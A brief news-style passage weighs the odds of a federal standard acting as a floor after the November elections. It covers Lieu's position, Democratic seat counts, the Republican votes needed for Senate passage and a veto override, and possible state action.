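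The November elections made a federal floor more likely but far from certain. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling. Lau and colleagues count Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support one. If Trump vetoed it, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override him. States may act sooner, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments.
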